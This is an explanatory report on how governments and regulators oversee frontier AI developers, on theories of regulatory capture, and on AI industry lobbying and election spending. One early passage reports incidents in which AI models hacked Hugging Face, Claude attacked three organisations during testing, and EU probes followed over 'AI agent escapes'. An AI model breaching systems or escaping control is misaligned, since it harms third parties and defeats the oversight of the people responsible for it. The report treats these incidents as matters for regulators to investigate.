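# Relations between governments, regulators and frontier AI developers: independence, capacity and regulatory capture

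## Who oversees frontier AI developers and what independence means

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a user's behalf. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Lawmakers need a more precise definition. California's 2025 statute defines a frontier model as one whose training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Because the technology changes, a state department must review these definitions every year from 2027 and consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model falls under the law.

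The basic difficulty for overseers is that nearly everything they would like to know about a frontier model starts out inside the company that built it, including what went into the training, how the model behaved in internal tests, and which stronger models exist that nobody outside has seen. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) described this information asymmetry, stating that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies and that no outsider could verify the results.

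Governments now test models themselves, but they can still depend on developers for information about incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the European Commission wrote to both companies in October to ask for more details, including whether the breaches had affected anyone in the EU. On the public account, the Commission started from the companies' own announcements and relied on the same companies for further details.

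The companies depend on governments too, for permission to sell, public contracts and official goodwill, and a government can withhold all of these at short notice. In 2026 the US administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts.

### Regulators, testing institutes and standards bodies

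People often use the term "AI regulators" for bodies with different jobs. A regulator has the legal power to make or enforce rules for companies, demand answers from them and punish refusal. A testing institute examines a product and reports what it finds, and somebody else decides what to do about it. A standards body writes shared methods and specifications that companies can choose to adopt.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares AI oversight with US car safety, where one agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. For frontier AI, several bodies divide these jobs, and much of the work is voluntary.

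The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, is the classic example of a standards body. It dates from 1901, keeps official time with atomic clocks and has shaped US standards for encryption and mobile networks, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). Voluntary standards can gain legal weight indirectly. California, for example, requires large developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety procedures. In Europe, the officials who enforce the AI Act also work with the standards organisations CEN/CENELEC and ETSI on technical standards for compliance, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026).

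### The main overseers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) sits within NIST. The government renamed it in autumn 2026, and its current mandate appears under the new title in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI tests models and helps industry develop voluntary standards. It cannot compel anyone, and companies take part "on a voluntary basis", according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. But Transformer found that nobody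 in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the export controls took it offline, and apparently had little influence on the decision. The federal government can stop a model, but the power to do so lies elsewhere in the Commerce Department and in the White House.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its founding paper stated that it "is not a regulator", that it would not certify any system as safe and that it would bear no responsibility for release decisions. It tests leading models before and after release, under voluntary agreements with developers, and advises ministers. Its access came into doubt in September 2026, when reports appeared that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending a US review.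 The institute wrote that month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that testing of the latest generation was under way, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as reported in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Britain has no dedicated AI statute, though Narayan had raised the possibility of one in August if voluntary arrangements stopped working, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said the government's October plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

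The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a full regulator with sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities handle most other AI systems (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). Until 2 August 2026 it could engage with developers only informally. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model directly (with access to source code if needed), order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, ranks these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI. The office sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety,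 security and outside evaluation, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Bloomberg reported that by early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI over the summer's incidents, though it had so far sent only requests for information.

In the US, California and New York have written their own frontier AI laws. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The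 Attorney General enforces civil penalties, according to the digest to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). These requirements cover statements and reports that the developer writes, and no official receives the model itself.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its framework and transparency-report duties match California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes. But developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and large developers must file a disclosure statement before developing or deploying a frontier model in the state and share the cost of administering that duty, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.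 Both laws rely on disclosure for outside checking. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, as the text of California's SB 53 at AGORA shows, and must state in its transparency report how far outside evaluators took part.

### Independence from whom, and with what means

Debates about whether the bodies that oversee frontier AI developers are "independent" tend to conflate independence from industry, political independence and capacity. An agency is independent from industry if it can reach and publish findings that the companies it oversees dislike, and politically independent if it can do the same with findings that the government of the day dislikes. Both definitions include publication because an agency may reach an unwelcome conclusion and then withhold it. Capacity is the staff, skills, money, computing power and legal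 authority an agency needs to check what companies tell it.

An agency can have capacity, independence from industry or political independence without having the other two. Suppose a new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, the developer wants to launch it next week, and the government has promised voters the jobs that the launch would bring. An agency with only capacity finds the flaw within days, but its senior staff soften the report because they hope to work for the developer, and a minister then shelves it. An agency with only independence from industry is willing to embarrass the developer, but it has nobody who can run the test, and the minister would block publication anyway. In an agency with only political independence, no minister can dismiss the director, but the director believes the developer's own safety report because he or she learned most of the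 subject from the developer's engineers.

Real agencies combine strengths and weaknesses. CAISI is small, but Transformer describes its technical talent as widely thought to be among the strongest in Washington. Yet by November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News reported that some critics feared findings might now be changed or withheld in deference to the tech industry. Their worry links political influence with industry influence, because an overseer that serves a government favouring the industry may end up serving the companies as well. Others saw an advantage in reporting to the White House, since an office close to the president might gain prominence and perhaps money.

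The EU AI Office, by contrast, has formidable legal authority but, in Christoph's judgment, too few resources for its mandate. In Britain, the Prime Minister asked UK AISI to publish a letter in which it had briefed him on the growing risks of AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. This gave the public an alarming assessment, but it is weak evidence of political independence because the Prime Minister wanted the letter published. A harder test would be whether UK AISI could publish a letter that he wanted withheld.

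All three bodies also work close to people whose job is to promote AI. Under its mandate, CAISI is industry's "primary point of contact" in government and is meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The EU AI Office helps run the Commission's programmes for AI adoption and investment. UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in 2026. In the same reshuffle, the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the civil service, according to its *Machinery of Government changes*. An agency has a dual mandate when it must both promote an industry and police it. CAISI comes close to having one, although it polices very little. The British case is milder because the two jobs are in the same department but the institute itself has no duty to promote AI.

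### Why distance is not enough

Keeping officials away from the companies might reduce the risk of capture, but their agency would then have to work from released products and published documents. It would never see an unreleased model or a version without safeguards, and it would hear about most internal failures only if the company chose to announce them. UK AISI attributes its "privileged access" to developers' methods to close collaboration with them, and it advertises that its chief technology officer once led the governance team at OpenAI. This contact seems to help. Transformer noted that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is a crude measure, since the company decides what goes in the document and CAISI might be sharing its results only within government.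 Still, an agency with no contact probably could not have found those flaws before release.

There are equally practical reasons against closeness. A tester who needs a company's invitation to test its next model has a reason to soften its report on the current one, even if nobody makes a threat. Officials who work closely with a company's engineers may also adopt their views about which risks are serious and which precautions are excessive. This is one path to regulatory capture, in which industry influence leads to policy that goes against the public interest. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, saw something similar in CAISI's creation. CAISI replaced the US AI Safety Institute, which had a mission to work with academics and civil society, and Oduro argued that industry had now displaced them. Her evidence is a change of mandate, which shows whom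 the government wanted CAISI to serve but does not show that CAISI's testers have biased any results.

Legal powers reduce the problem but don't remove it. The EU AI Office can demand access, so a developer cannot retaliate against a harsh finding by refusing it. But officials who can demand any document still have to know which ones to request, and most of those documents will be the company's descriptions of its own work. The AI Act also provides for a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the office requests access to a model or orders a remedy, so even the strongest regulator on the list has reason to talk to the companies first. The remaining problem is how to design arrangements for staff, money, access and publication that let regulators work closely with developers and still judge them independently.

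## How regulatory capture works and how to recognise it

Most accounts of regulatory capture start from *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase does not appear in the article. Political scientists had already accused particular agencies of siding with the firms they oversaw. Stigler offered a general explanation, arguing that industries usually acquire regulation because they want it, and that it then operates mainly for their benefit.

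### Why a small industry can beat a large public

A government can compel people, which no company can do. Stigler listed four ways an industry might want a government to use that power: to pay it subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products (as butter producers wanted for margarine), and fix prices. He expected industries to prefer barriers to entry over cash subsidies, because subsidies would attract new firms that would take a share. US oil refiners, for instance, obtained import quotas that cost the country $5 billion a year or more in higher prices. About half that sum in cash would have been equally attractive to them, but a subsidy would have drawn in new refineries.

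Voters put up with this because each of them loses little, while a few firms gain a lot. Economists call this concentrated benefits and diffuse costs. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million people $3 a year and passes the $300 million to three firms. Each firm has $100 million a year at stake, enough to pay for lobbyists, campaign donations and close monitoring of the legislation. A citizen would spend more than $3 worth of time just finding out that the rule exists.

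Stigler's evidence was suggestive but uneven. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana capped loads at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but at 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Across the states, truck weight limits were looser where railways carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks. But they were also looser where more farmers had trucks and where the roads were better, so the railways were clearly not the only influence on the limits. Stigler had less success explaining when states began to license occupations such as barbers and vets, and he admitted that more than half the coefficients were statistically insignificant. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket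 lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses.

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, explained in 1976 why even a friendly regulator rarely gives an industry everything it wants. In his model, a politician sets the price of a regulated product and needs support from both producers and consumers. Starting from the price that maximises the industry's profit, a small cut barely reduces that profit but saves every consumer money. The politician therefore gains support by setting the price somewhat below the level a monopolist would choose. Something similar may hold for safety rules, where the first few requirements cost developers little and reassure many voters. If so, an agency can impose rules that companies complain about and still be under heavy industry influence.

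### How an agency can hide evidence

Stigler and Peltzman said little about what happens inside government between politicians and their officials. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988, final version 1991), Laffont and Tirole built a model with three tiers: a firm, an agency and Congress.

The firm knows whether it is efficient or inefficient by nature, and it can also lower its costs through effort. Congress sees only the firm's costs, its output and whatever the agency reports, so it cannot tell whether a firm with high costs has poor technology or is making little effort. An efficient firm can therefore pose as an inefficient one, meet the same cost target with less effort and keep the difference as profit, which economists call an information rent.

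The agency's job is to find out whether the firm is efficient. With a probability that depends on its budget, it obtains proof of the answer, and otherwise it learns nothing. It cannot forge proof, but it can conceal what it finds and report that the search failed. An inefficient firm earns no rent whether or not the agency discloses the proof, so it has no reason to care. An efficient firm would lose its rent if the agency disclosed the proof, so it would pay the agency to conceal it.

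Paying is wasteful, however. A cash bribe exposes both sides to prosecution, and an expensive dinner is worth less to the official than it costs the firm. Laffont and Tirole represent this waste with a number, λ. Giving the agency a benefit worth one dollar costs the firm 1 + λ dollars. A firm that would gain G from concealment can therefore offer the agency a benefit worth at most G / (1 + λ). Hiding the proof does not pay as long as R, the agency's extra reward for disclosing it, is at least as large:

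R ≥ G / (1 + λ)

Some invented figures show how the condition behaves.

| Situation | Firm's gain from concealment | Cost to the firm of $1 of benefit to the agency | Smallest reward that prevents hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $60 million | $3 | $20 million |
| Stricter ethics rules | $60 million | $6 | $10 million |
| Less at stake for the firm | $30 million | $3 | $10 million |

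Rewards cost taxpayers money, so Congress in the model also reduces the information rent at stake by reimbursing more of the firm's actual costs and letting it keep less of any saving. This weakens the firm's reason to cut costs, so the threat of capture does damage even though no bribe is paid once Congress has designed its contracts properly. The efficient firm ends up with a smaller rent than if it could not influence the agency at all.

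For an AI agency, the proof might be a test result showing that a new model can help with a serious cyberattack. If the agency kept quiet, the developer could launch on schedule. Public officials do not normally receive bonuses for such findings, so the reward would have to be promotion, professional credit or a larger budget, all of which depend on someone higher up wanting to hear the result. Capacity also matters, because an agency that never finds anything has nothing to withhold in exchange for favours.

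Laffont and Tirole also departed from Stigler on which groups have power. In their model, a group that is willing to pay has influence only if it also gains from keeping Congress ignorant. Consumers who want plentiful output never gain from that, so they have no influence over the agency however well they organise. Local residents who want less output because production pollutes sometimes do gain, and their pressure then adds to the firm's instead of cancelling it.

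The model's weakest assumption is that Congress wants what is best for society. Laffont and Tirole call this an oversimplification, since interest groups try to influence legislators too. It is a serious one for frontier AI, because a government that wants an AI model launched for its own reasons will not reward an agency for finding a flaw. The condition then fails even if the company offers the agency no favours.

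### Capture without a bribe

The legal scholar James Kwak described what he called cultural capture, in which officials, unlike those in this model, are not knowingly hiding anything. According to Moss and Carpenter's summary of his argument in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, regulators may absorb an industry's view of the world so thoroughly that they believe they are serving the public when they advance the industry's aims.

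He identified three channels for it. Officials are more likely to adopt the positions of people they see as members of their own group, people in their social networks, and people they regard as having higher status. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses these categories to study AI policy. It illustrates status with a legislator who wants to associate with the chief executives of a fashionable industry and ends up sharing their views.

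A reward for disclosure does little against cultural capture, because the official sees nothing worth disclosing. Kwak proposed instead that agencies consult varied, independent experts and appoint "devil's advocates" to argue against the prevailing view.

Cultural capture is also very hard to prove, because people come to agree with an industry for many reasons, including that the industry is sometimes right. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, count a shift in officials' thinking as capture only if it harms the public and firms deliberately worked to bring it about. By that standard, an official who picks up a developer's outlook from former colleagues, without anyone at the company intending it, has not been captured, although the public could suffer just as much. Wei and colleagues' account is broader, since it accepts that companies may simply take advantage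 of existing social ties.

Carpenter and Moss have good reason to be strict. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new federal railway commission. The older such a commission got, he wrote, the more inclined it would be to take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter is a prediction by a man with an interest in the matter, not a record of what the commissioners went on to do, yet scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence that the railways captured the commission.

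### Weak, strong and corrosive capture

Stigler's followers often went straight from finding capture to recommending deregulation. Carpenter and Moss object that capture comes in degrees. They call capture weak if industry influence makes a regulation worse but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation. Capture is strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new policy and a new agency.

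If a regulation only has to break even to be worth having, capture is weak when the benefits exceed the ordinary costs plus the loss caused by capture, and strong when they fall short. A hypothetical rule might have benefits of $100 million a year and ordinary costs of $40 million. If industry influence destroys $30 million of value a year, the public is still $30 million ahead and the rule is worth repairing. If it destroys $70 million, the public loses $10 million a year by keeping the rule as it is.

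Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture is rare. Their volume found little credible evidence of strong capture, though it covered a limited set of mostly American agencies. B and C are also much harder to measure than the formula suggests, above all for AI rules meant to prevent disasters that have not happened.

Stigler worried about industries that acquire regulation, but Carpenter and Moss think the more common problem in recent decades has been industries that weaken it. In what they call corrosive capture, organised firms make rules or their enforcement less strict than the legislature intended or the public interest requires. In one of their examples, two federal banking agencies declared in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised. Deregulation is obviously a poor remedy for this kind of capture.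 After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US government replaced the Minerals Management Service, the agency responsible for offshore drilling, rather than leave drilling unregulated.

### What counts as evidence

Wei and colleagues' definition of regulatory capture requires both a policy outcome against the public interest and industry influence that produced it. The outcome can be a weak rule, a missing rule, an exemption for one company or an agency without the money to do its work. The definition excludes bad laws that companies did not influence, as well as heavy lobbying that leads to a good law or to no change.

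Carpenter and Moss turn a similar definition into a standard of proof. Anyone alleging capture must first define the public interest specifically enough that someone else could show the definition to be wrong. The accuser must then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing that the industry had a motive is not enough, because nearly every regulated firm has one.

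A company's satisfaction with a rule is therefore weak evidence of capture. The economist Roger Noll warned that every policy makes somebody better off, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find them. Stigler had recommended this method of inferring a law's true purpose from its effects. It fails when a rule benefits both the industry and other people, or when the industry benefits by accident.

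In 1927, for example, the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the range of frequencies open to broadcasters, which protected existing stations from new competition. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence in the historical record that the stations had exerted improper influence, although earlier writers had treated the decision as a classic case of capture. The stations had no need to exert such influence, because listeners and radio manufacturers also supported the decision, which kept costs down and reception clear.

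The Minerals Management Service is a less clear-cut case. Christopher Carrigan found that industry did put pressure on the agency, but also that voters and elected legislators wanted drilling and had given the agency aims that were hard to reconcile. An agency in that position may favour companies because it is doing what elected politicians want. Critics who see only the favourable decisions would call for distance from industry, when part of the problem is the agency's instructions or its lack of political independence. Nolan McCarty showed in theory that when a subject is very complex, honest regulators may produce results that favour industry because they need its specialised information. Some of those results may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

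Even the best-documented cases of capture are not fully proven. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, one of Stigler's examples, probably comes closest, but they still find the evidence of deliberate industry action incomplete. Dal Bó, in *Regulatory Capture* (2006), reviewed a range of theories in which industries influence regulators through the prospect of future jobs, selective information or threats, and judged that empirical evidence on the causes and consequences of capture was scarce. Moss and Carpenter thought this was still broadly true when they wrote, though becoming less so.

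Carpenter and Moss accept that such a high standard may miss real cases, and the risk is probably greater in AI, where most information about industry influence is private. Still, the standard helps to separate what critics have shown from what they suspect. For example, the change in CAISI's mandate that Oduro criticised is evidence of a shift in policy, but it doesn't show whether companies caused the shift or the government wanted it anyway.

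### Do developers want licensing in order to shut out rivals?

When people in AI policy accuse a company of regulatory capture, they usually mean the kind Stigler described. Wei and colleagues found that most commentators use the term when established companies support strict rules, such as requiring a licence to develop advanced models, to keep newcomers out. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some accusers, who include companies and investors with their own reasons to oppose regulation.

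The suspicion has a sound theoretical basis. Stigler hypothesised that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry, and he considered licensing an effective barrier because working without a licence is a crime. Safety rules made in good faith can also restrict entry. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports Peltzman's observations that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and that the US banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to exit. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Dickinson applies the argument to AI. He expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and would rather rely on the general law of fraud, contract and liability for harm.

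Wei and colleagues interviewed a former congressional staffer who described a subtler form of capture. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, because its own costs will hardly change while its competitors have to meet the same standard.

One argument against the charge is that training a frontier model already costs too much for most firms. An economist in the same study thought this made regulatory barriers irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. If complying with a licence cost $10 million, to take an invented figure, it would add 1 percent to the cost of such a run. The same bill would ruin a firm that adapts an existing model for $1 million, if the licence applied to it. The effect of a licence therefore depends heavily on which firms the law covers. California applies its heaviest duties only above a revenue threshold, which spares most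 newcomers. Thresholds based on computing power are less reliable. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) warns that a threshold which covers only the frontier today will cover many more models before long, and eventually small firms that may be unable to comply.

Another interviewee said in early 2024 that AI developers were not yet trying to build barriers through regulation because their products were not yet a commercial success. That remark is now out of date, since a company with large revenues to protect has more reason to want to keep rivals out. The use of AI policy to affect competition came up in only three of the study's 17 interviews, and most of the experts were more worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Seventeen interviews are too few to settle the matter, and none of the experts worked for a company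 that develops general-purpose models, so the study has no direct testimony about those companies' motives.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the charge that developers seek licensing to shut out rivals is unproven so far. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and the EU do not require developers to hold a licence, so critics cannot yet point to a licensing law that harms the public. A company's request for such a law would show that industry acted, but not why, because a developer that fears its technology could ask for the same law as one that fears its competitors. The details the company wants in the law are better evidence of its purpose. A developer trying to shut out rivals would be expected to favour high fixed costs for everyone, and to lobby for them as hard in private as in public. Wei and colleagues report that many industry players who support regulation in public are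 much less supportive in private. If that is typical, the danger is mainly corrosive capture, in which industry weakens regulation, and companies' public enthusiasm for licensing is a poor guide to it.

Licensing could still be a bad idea even if nobody captured the system, because the harm from reduced competition could outweigh the gain in safety. Critics can make this argument about its effects without knowing anyone's motives.

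### Is AI unusually prone to capture?

Dickinson argues that the processes that produce law for fast-moving technology are prone to capture by their best-organised constituents, in this case the big technology companies. The danger could be greater in AI because innovation is fast, companies know far more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. The older theories help to explain why each of these conditions might matter.

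Fast innovation makes an agency's knowledge go out of date, and the quickest way to update it is to ask the companies. Officials then tend to learn about a new risk in terms the developer has chosen. Dickinson adds that rulemaking is slow, so agencies turn to guidance documents and informal enforcement, which are harder for the public to follow. The information asymmetry also makes an agency's silence more valuable to firms. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the firm's whole gain comes from what Congress does not know. A small number of firms can also organise easily. Stigler conjectured that the more concentrated an industry is, the more it can spend on obtaining favourable laws, because fewer firms can leave others to pay.

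High status probably belongs on the list too. Few officials are in awe of the trucking industry, but many people regard AI developers as the leading experts on a technology that may change the world.

Some forces work against capture by frontier developers. The developers are fierce rivals, so each has reason to expose a rule that favours another. Their business customers also have the money and the motive to fight rules that would raise prices. Businesses have an incentive to oppose occupational licensing, and Stigler found that the licensed professions in his sample were less often employed by businesses than the unlicensed ones. Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator, argues that it would also face pressure from entrenched groups outside the AI industry, which could make it a worse regulator without making it serve the developers.

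Public attention is another protection, since a rule that voters have heard of is harder to weaken without public notice. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that enforcement of US mine safety rules changed with the political leadership and the issue's public prominence, beyond the influence of the mining companies. Their finding also suggests a weakness in this protection, because attention rises after an accident and then fades, while a company's interest in the rules is permanent. Although AI is constantly in the news, the details of testing protocols get much less coverage.

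Rivalry between firms should protect fairly well against barriers to entry, because any such barrier hurts some firms in the industry that have the means to complain. It should protect much less well against corrosive capture. Carpenter and Moss note that firms can agree more easily to call for lighter regulation, which lowers costs for all of them, than for a barrier that helps some and hurts others. Developers that compete for every customer may still all prefer a less demanding regulator.

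## How AI companies influence the writing of rules

A company has its best chance of influencing a rule before anyone has drafted it. Legislators first decide what the problem is, then gather evidence, write and amend a bill, and vote. In the United States, Congress may later override a state law. AI companies are active at every stage. The public knows most about the later stages, because US law requires companies to disclose spending on lobbying and elections but not how they frame a problem in private meetings.

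### Two attempts to map the influence

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each with policy experts from government, research and civil society. They showed each interviewee a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked whether anything was missing and which ways were most relevant to AI.

| Form of influence | What companies do | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
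|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Frame the problem and promote default solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, meet officials and testify | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers who in turn advise government | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' deference to experts and executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence journalists and news outlets | 7 |
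| Donations and gifts | Give money or favours to elected officials | 4 |

The counts measure what informed observers noticed rather than what changed policy. The sample was not random, and interviewees were responding to a list the researchers gave them. Most did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, though many worried about the level of industry influence. The low figure for donations is out of date because the industry's large election committees did not exist until 2025.

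In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) defined 27 mechanisms of capture and searched for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from a pool that researchers had shared in a private discussion forum, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. Two members of the team labelled each article separately and then settled their differences. Before discussion, they had chosen identical mechanisms for only 21 articles, partly overlapping ones for 44 and entirely different ones for 35.

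The final count was 249 instances. The most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 percent of the articles, closely followed by complaints about red tape. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the forum but in only 3 percent of the Reuters stories. This gap presumably reflects how the articles were selected rather than how much companies lobbied. People interested in capture share articles about lobbying, while a news agency reports events and seldom covers routine meetings with officials.

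Counting news reports can show which tactics reach the public and which arguments accompany them, but not how common the tactics are or whether they changed a rule. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure the extent of capture and that their results do not bear on cause and effect. Some of their mechanisms, such as "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", would not by themselves amount to capture as Wei and colleagues define it. Birhane and colleagues may be right that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, but that conclusion needs more support than the count provides.

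### Framing the problem and supplying the evidence

Several of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described companies telling policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China, or that a country must choose between safety and innovation. Companies can also exert influence more subtly, by offering a solution before the government has one. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules it had written for itself, and leading companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Experts worried that announcements like these set the agenda for regulation, because officials looking for a starting point could use them.

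On 29 September 2026, executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed at the White House that their companies would regulate themselves through internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. President Trump called the pact "morally binding", according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Such a pledge may improve safety, but it also gives legislators a reason to delay regulation.

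Once a debate over rules has begun, companies benefit from keeping it technical. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about strategy using the military's own statistics, which the military knows better and can always add to. Rules do need technical detail, but a debate confined to it excludes people who have a stake in the outcome but no engineers to help them take part.

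Companies also control much of the evidence. Interviewees mentioned that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that firms pick out flattering examples of how customers use AI. University researchers often need a company's computing power to study large models, which steers them towards questions the company finds useful. A company can also fund people who already agree with it, which brings their views to policymakers more often without changing any researcher's mind. Policymakers also receive evidence through formal public comments on proposed rules, which *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studies.

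### Lobbying

In 2023 the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States grew by 120 percent, and industry had hired 85 percent of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. That year, 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior European Commission members were with industry.

Spending has risen quickly since. Anthropic first registered to lobby the federal government in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). It spent more than forty times as much in the third quarter of 2026. The nine-month totals below combine quarterly filings that Infobae reported with first-half figures from PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

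| Company | July to September 2026 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | $6.04 million |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | $5.64 million |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | $3.75 million |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia reported a combined $5.79 million in lobbying spending for the third quarter. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, put the total at $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, since Nvidia reports under a definition in the tax code while OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the lobbying law. On either figure, frontier developers are still catching up with older technology companies. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

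The filings are more informative about the subjects companies raised than about their positions. OpenAI listed cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information, but a reader cannot tell from such a list whether a company wanted stricter or looser rules. Reports of private negotiations have the same problem. According to Newsquawk, the political news outlet Punchbowl reported in July 2026 that disagreements with Anthropic had put a bipartisan Senate agreement on an AI bill on hold. If so, one developer's objections could stall a bill that senators from both parties had nearly agreed on, but a company might object because the bill was too weak or because it was too strong.

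### Paying for campaigns

A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs are now fighting over AI policy. Leading the Future, which opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, has $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, which wants more government oversight, had raised $80 million by September 2026, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports, from federal records and company statements, that Anthropic gave millions of this money to a nonprofit in the Public First network on condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections.

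The Leading the Future and Public First networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. They spent about 42 percent of it, $21.3 million, on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety bill. Leading the Future's network attacked him, Public First's supported him, and he lost in June.

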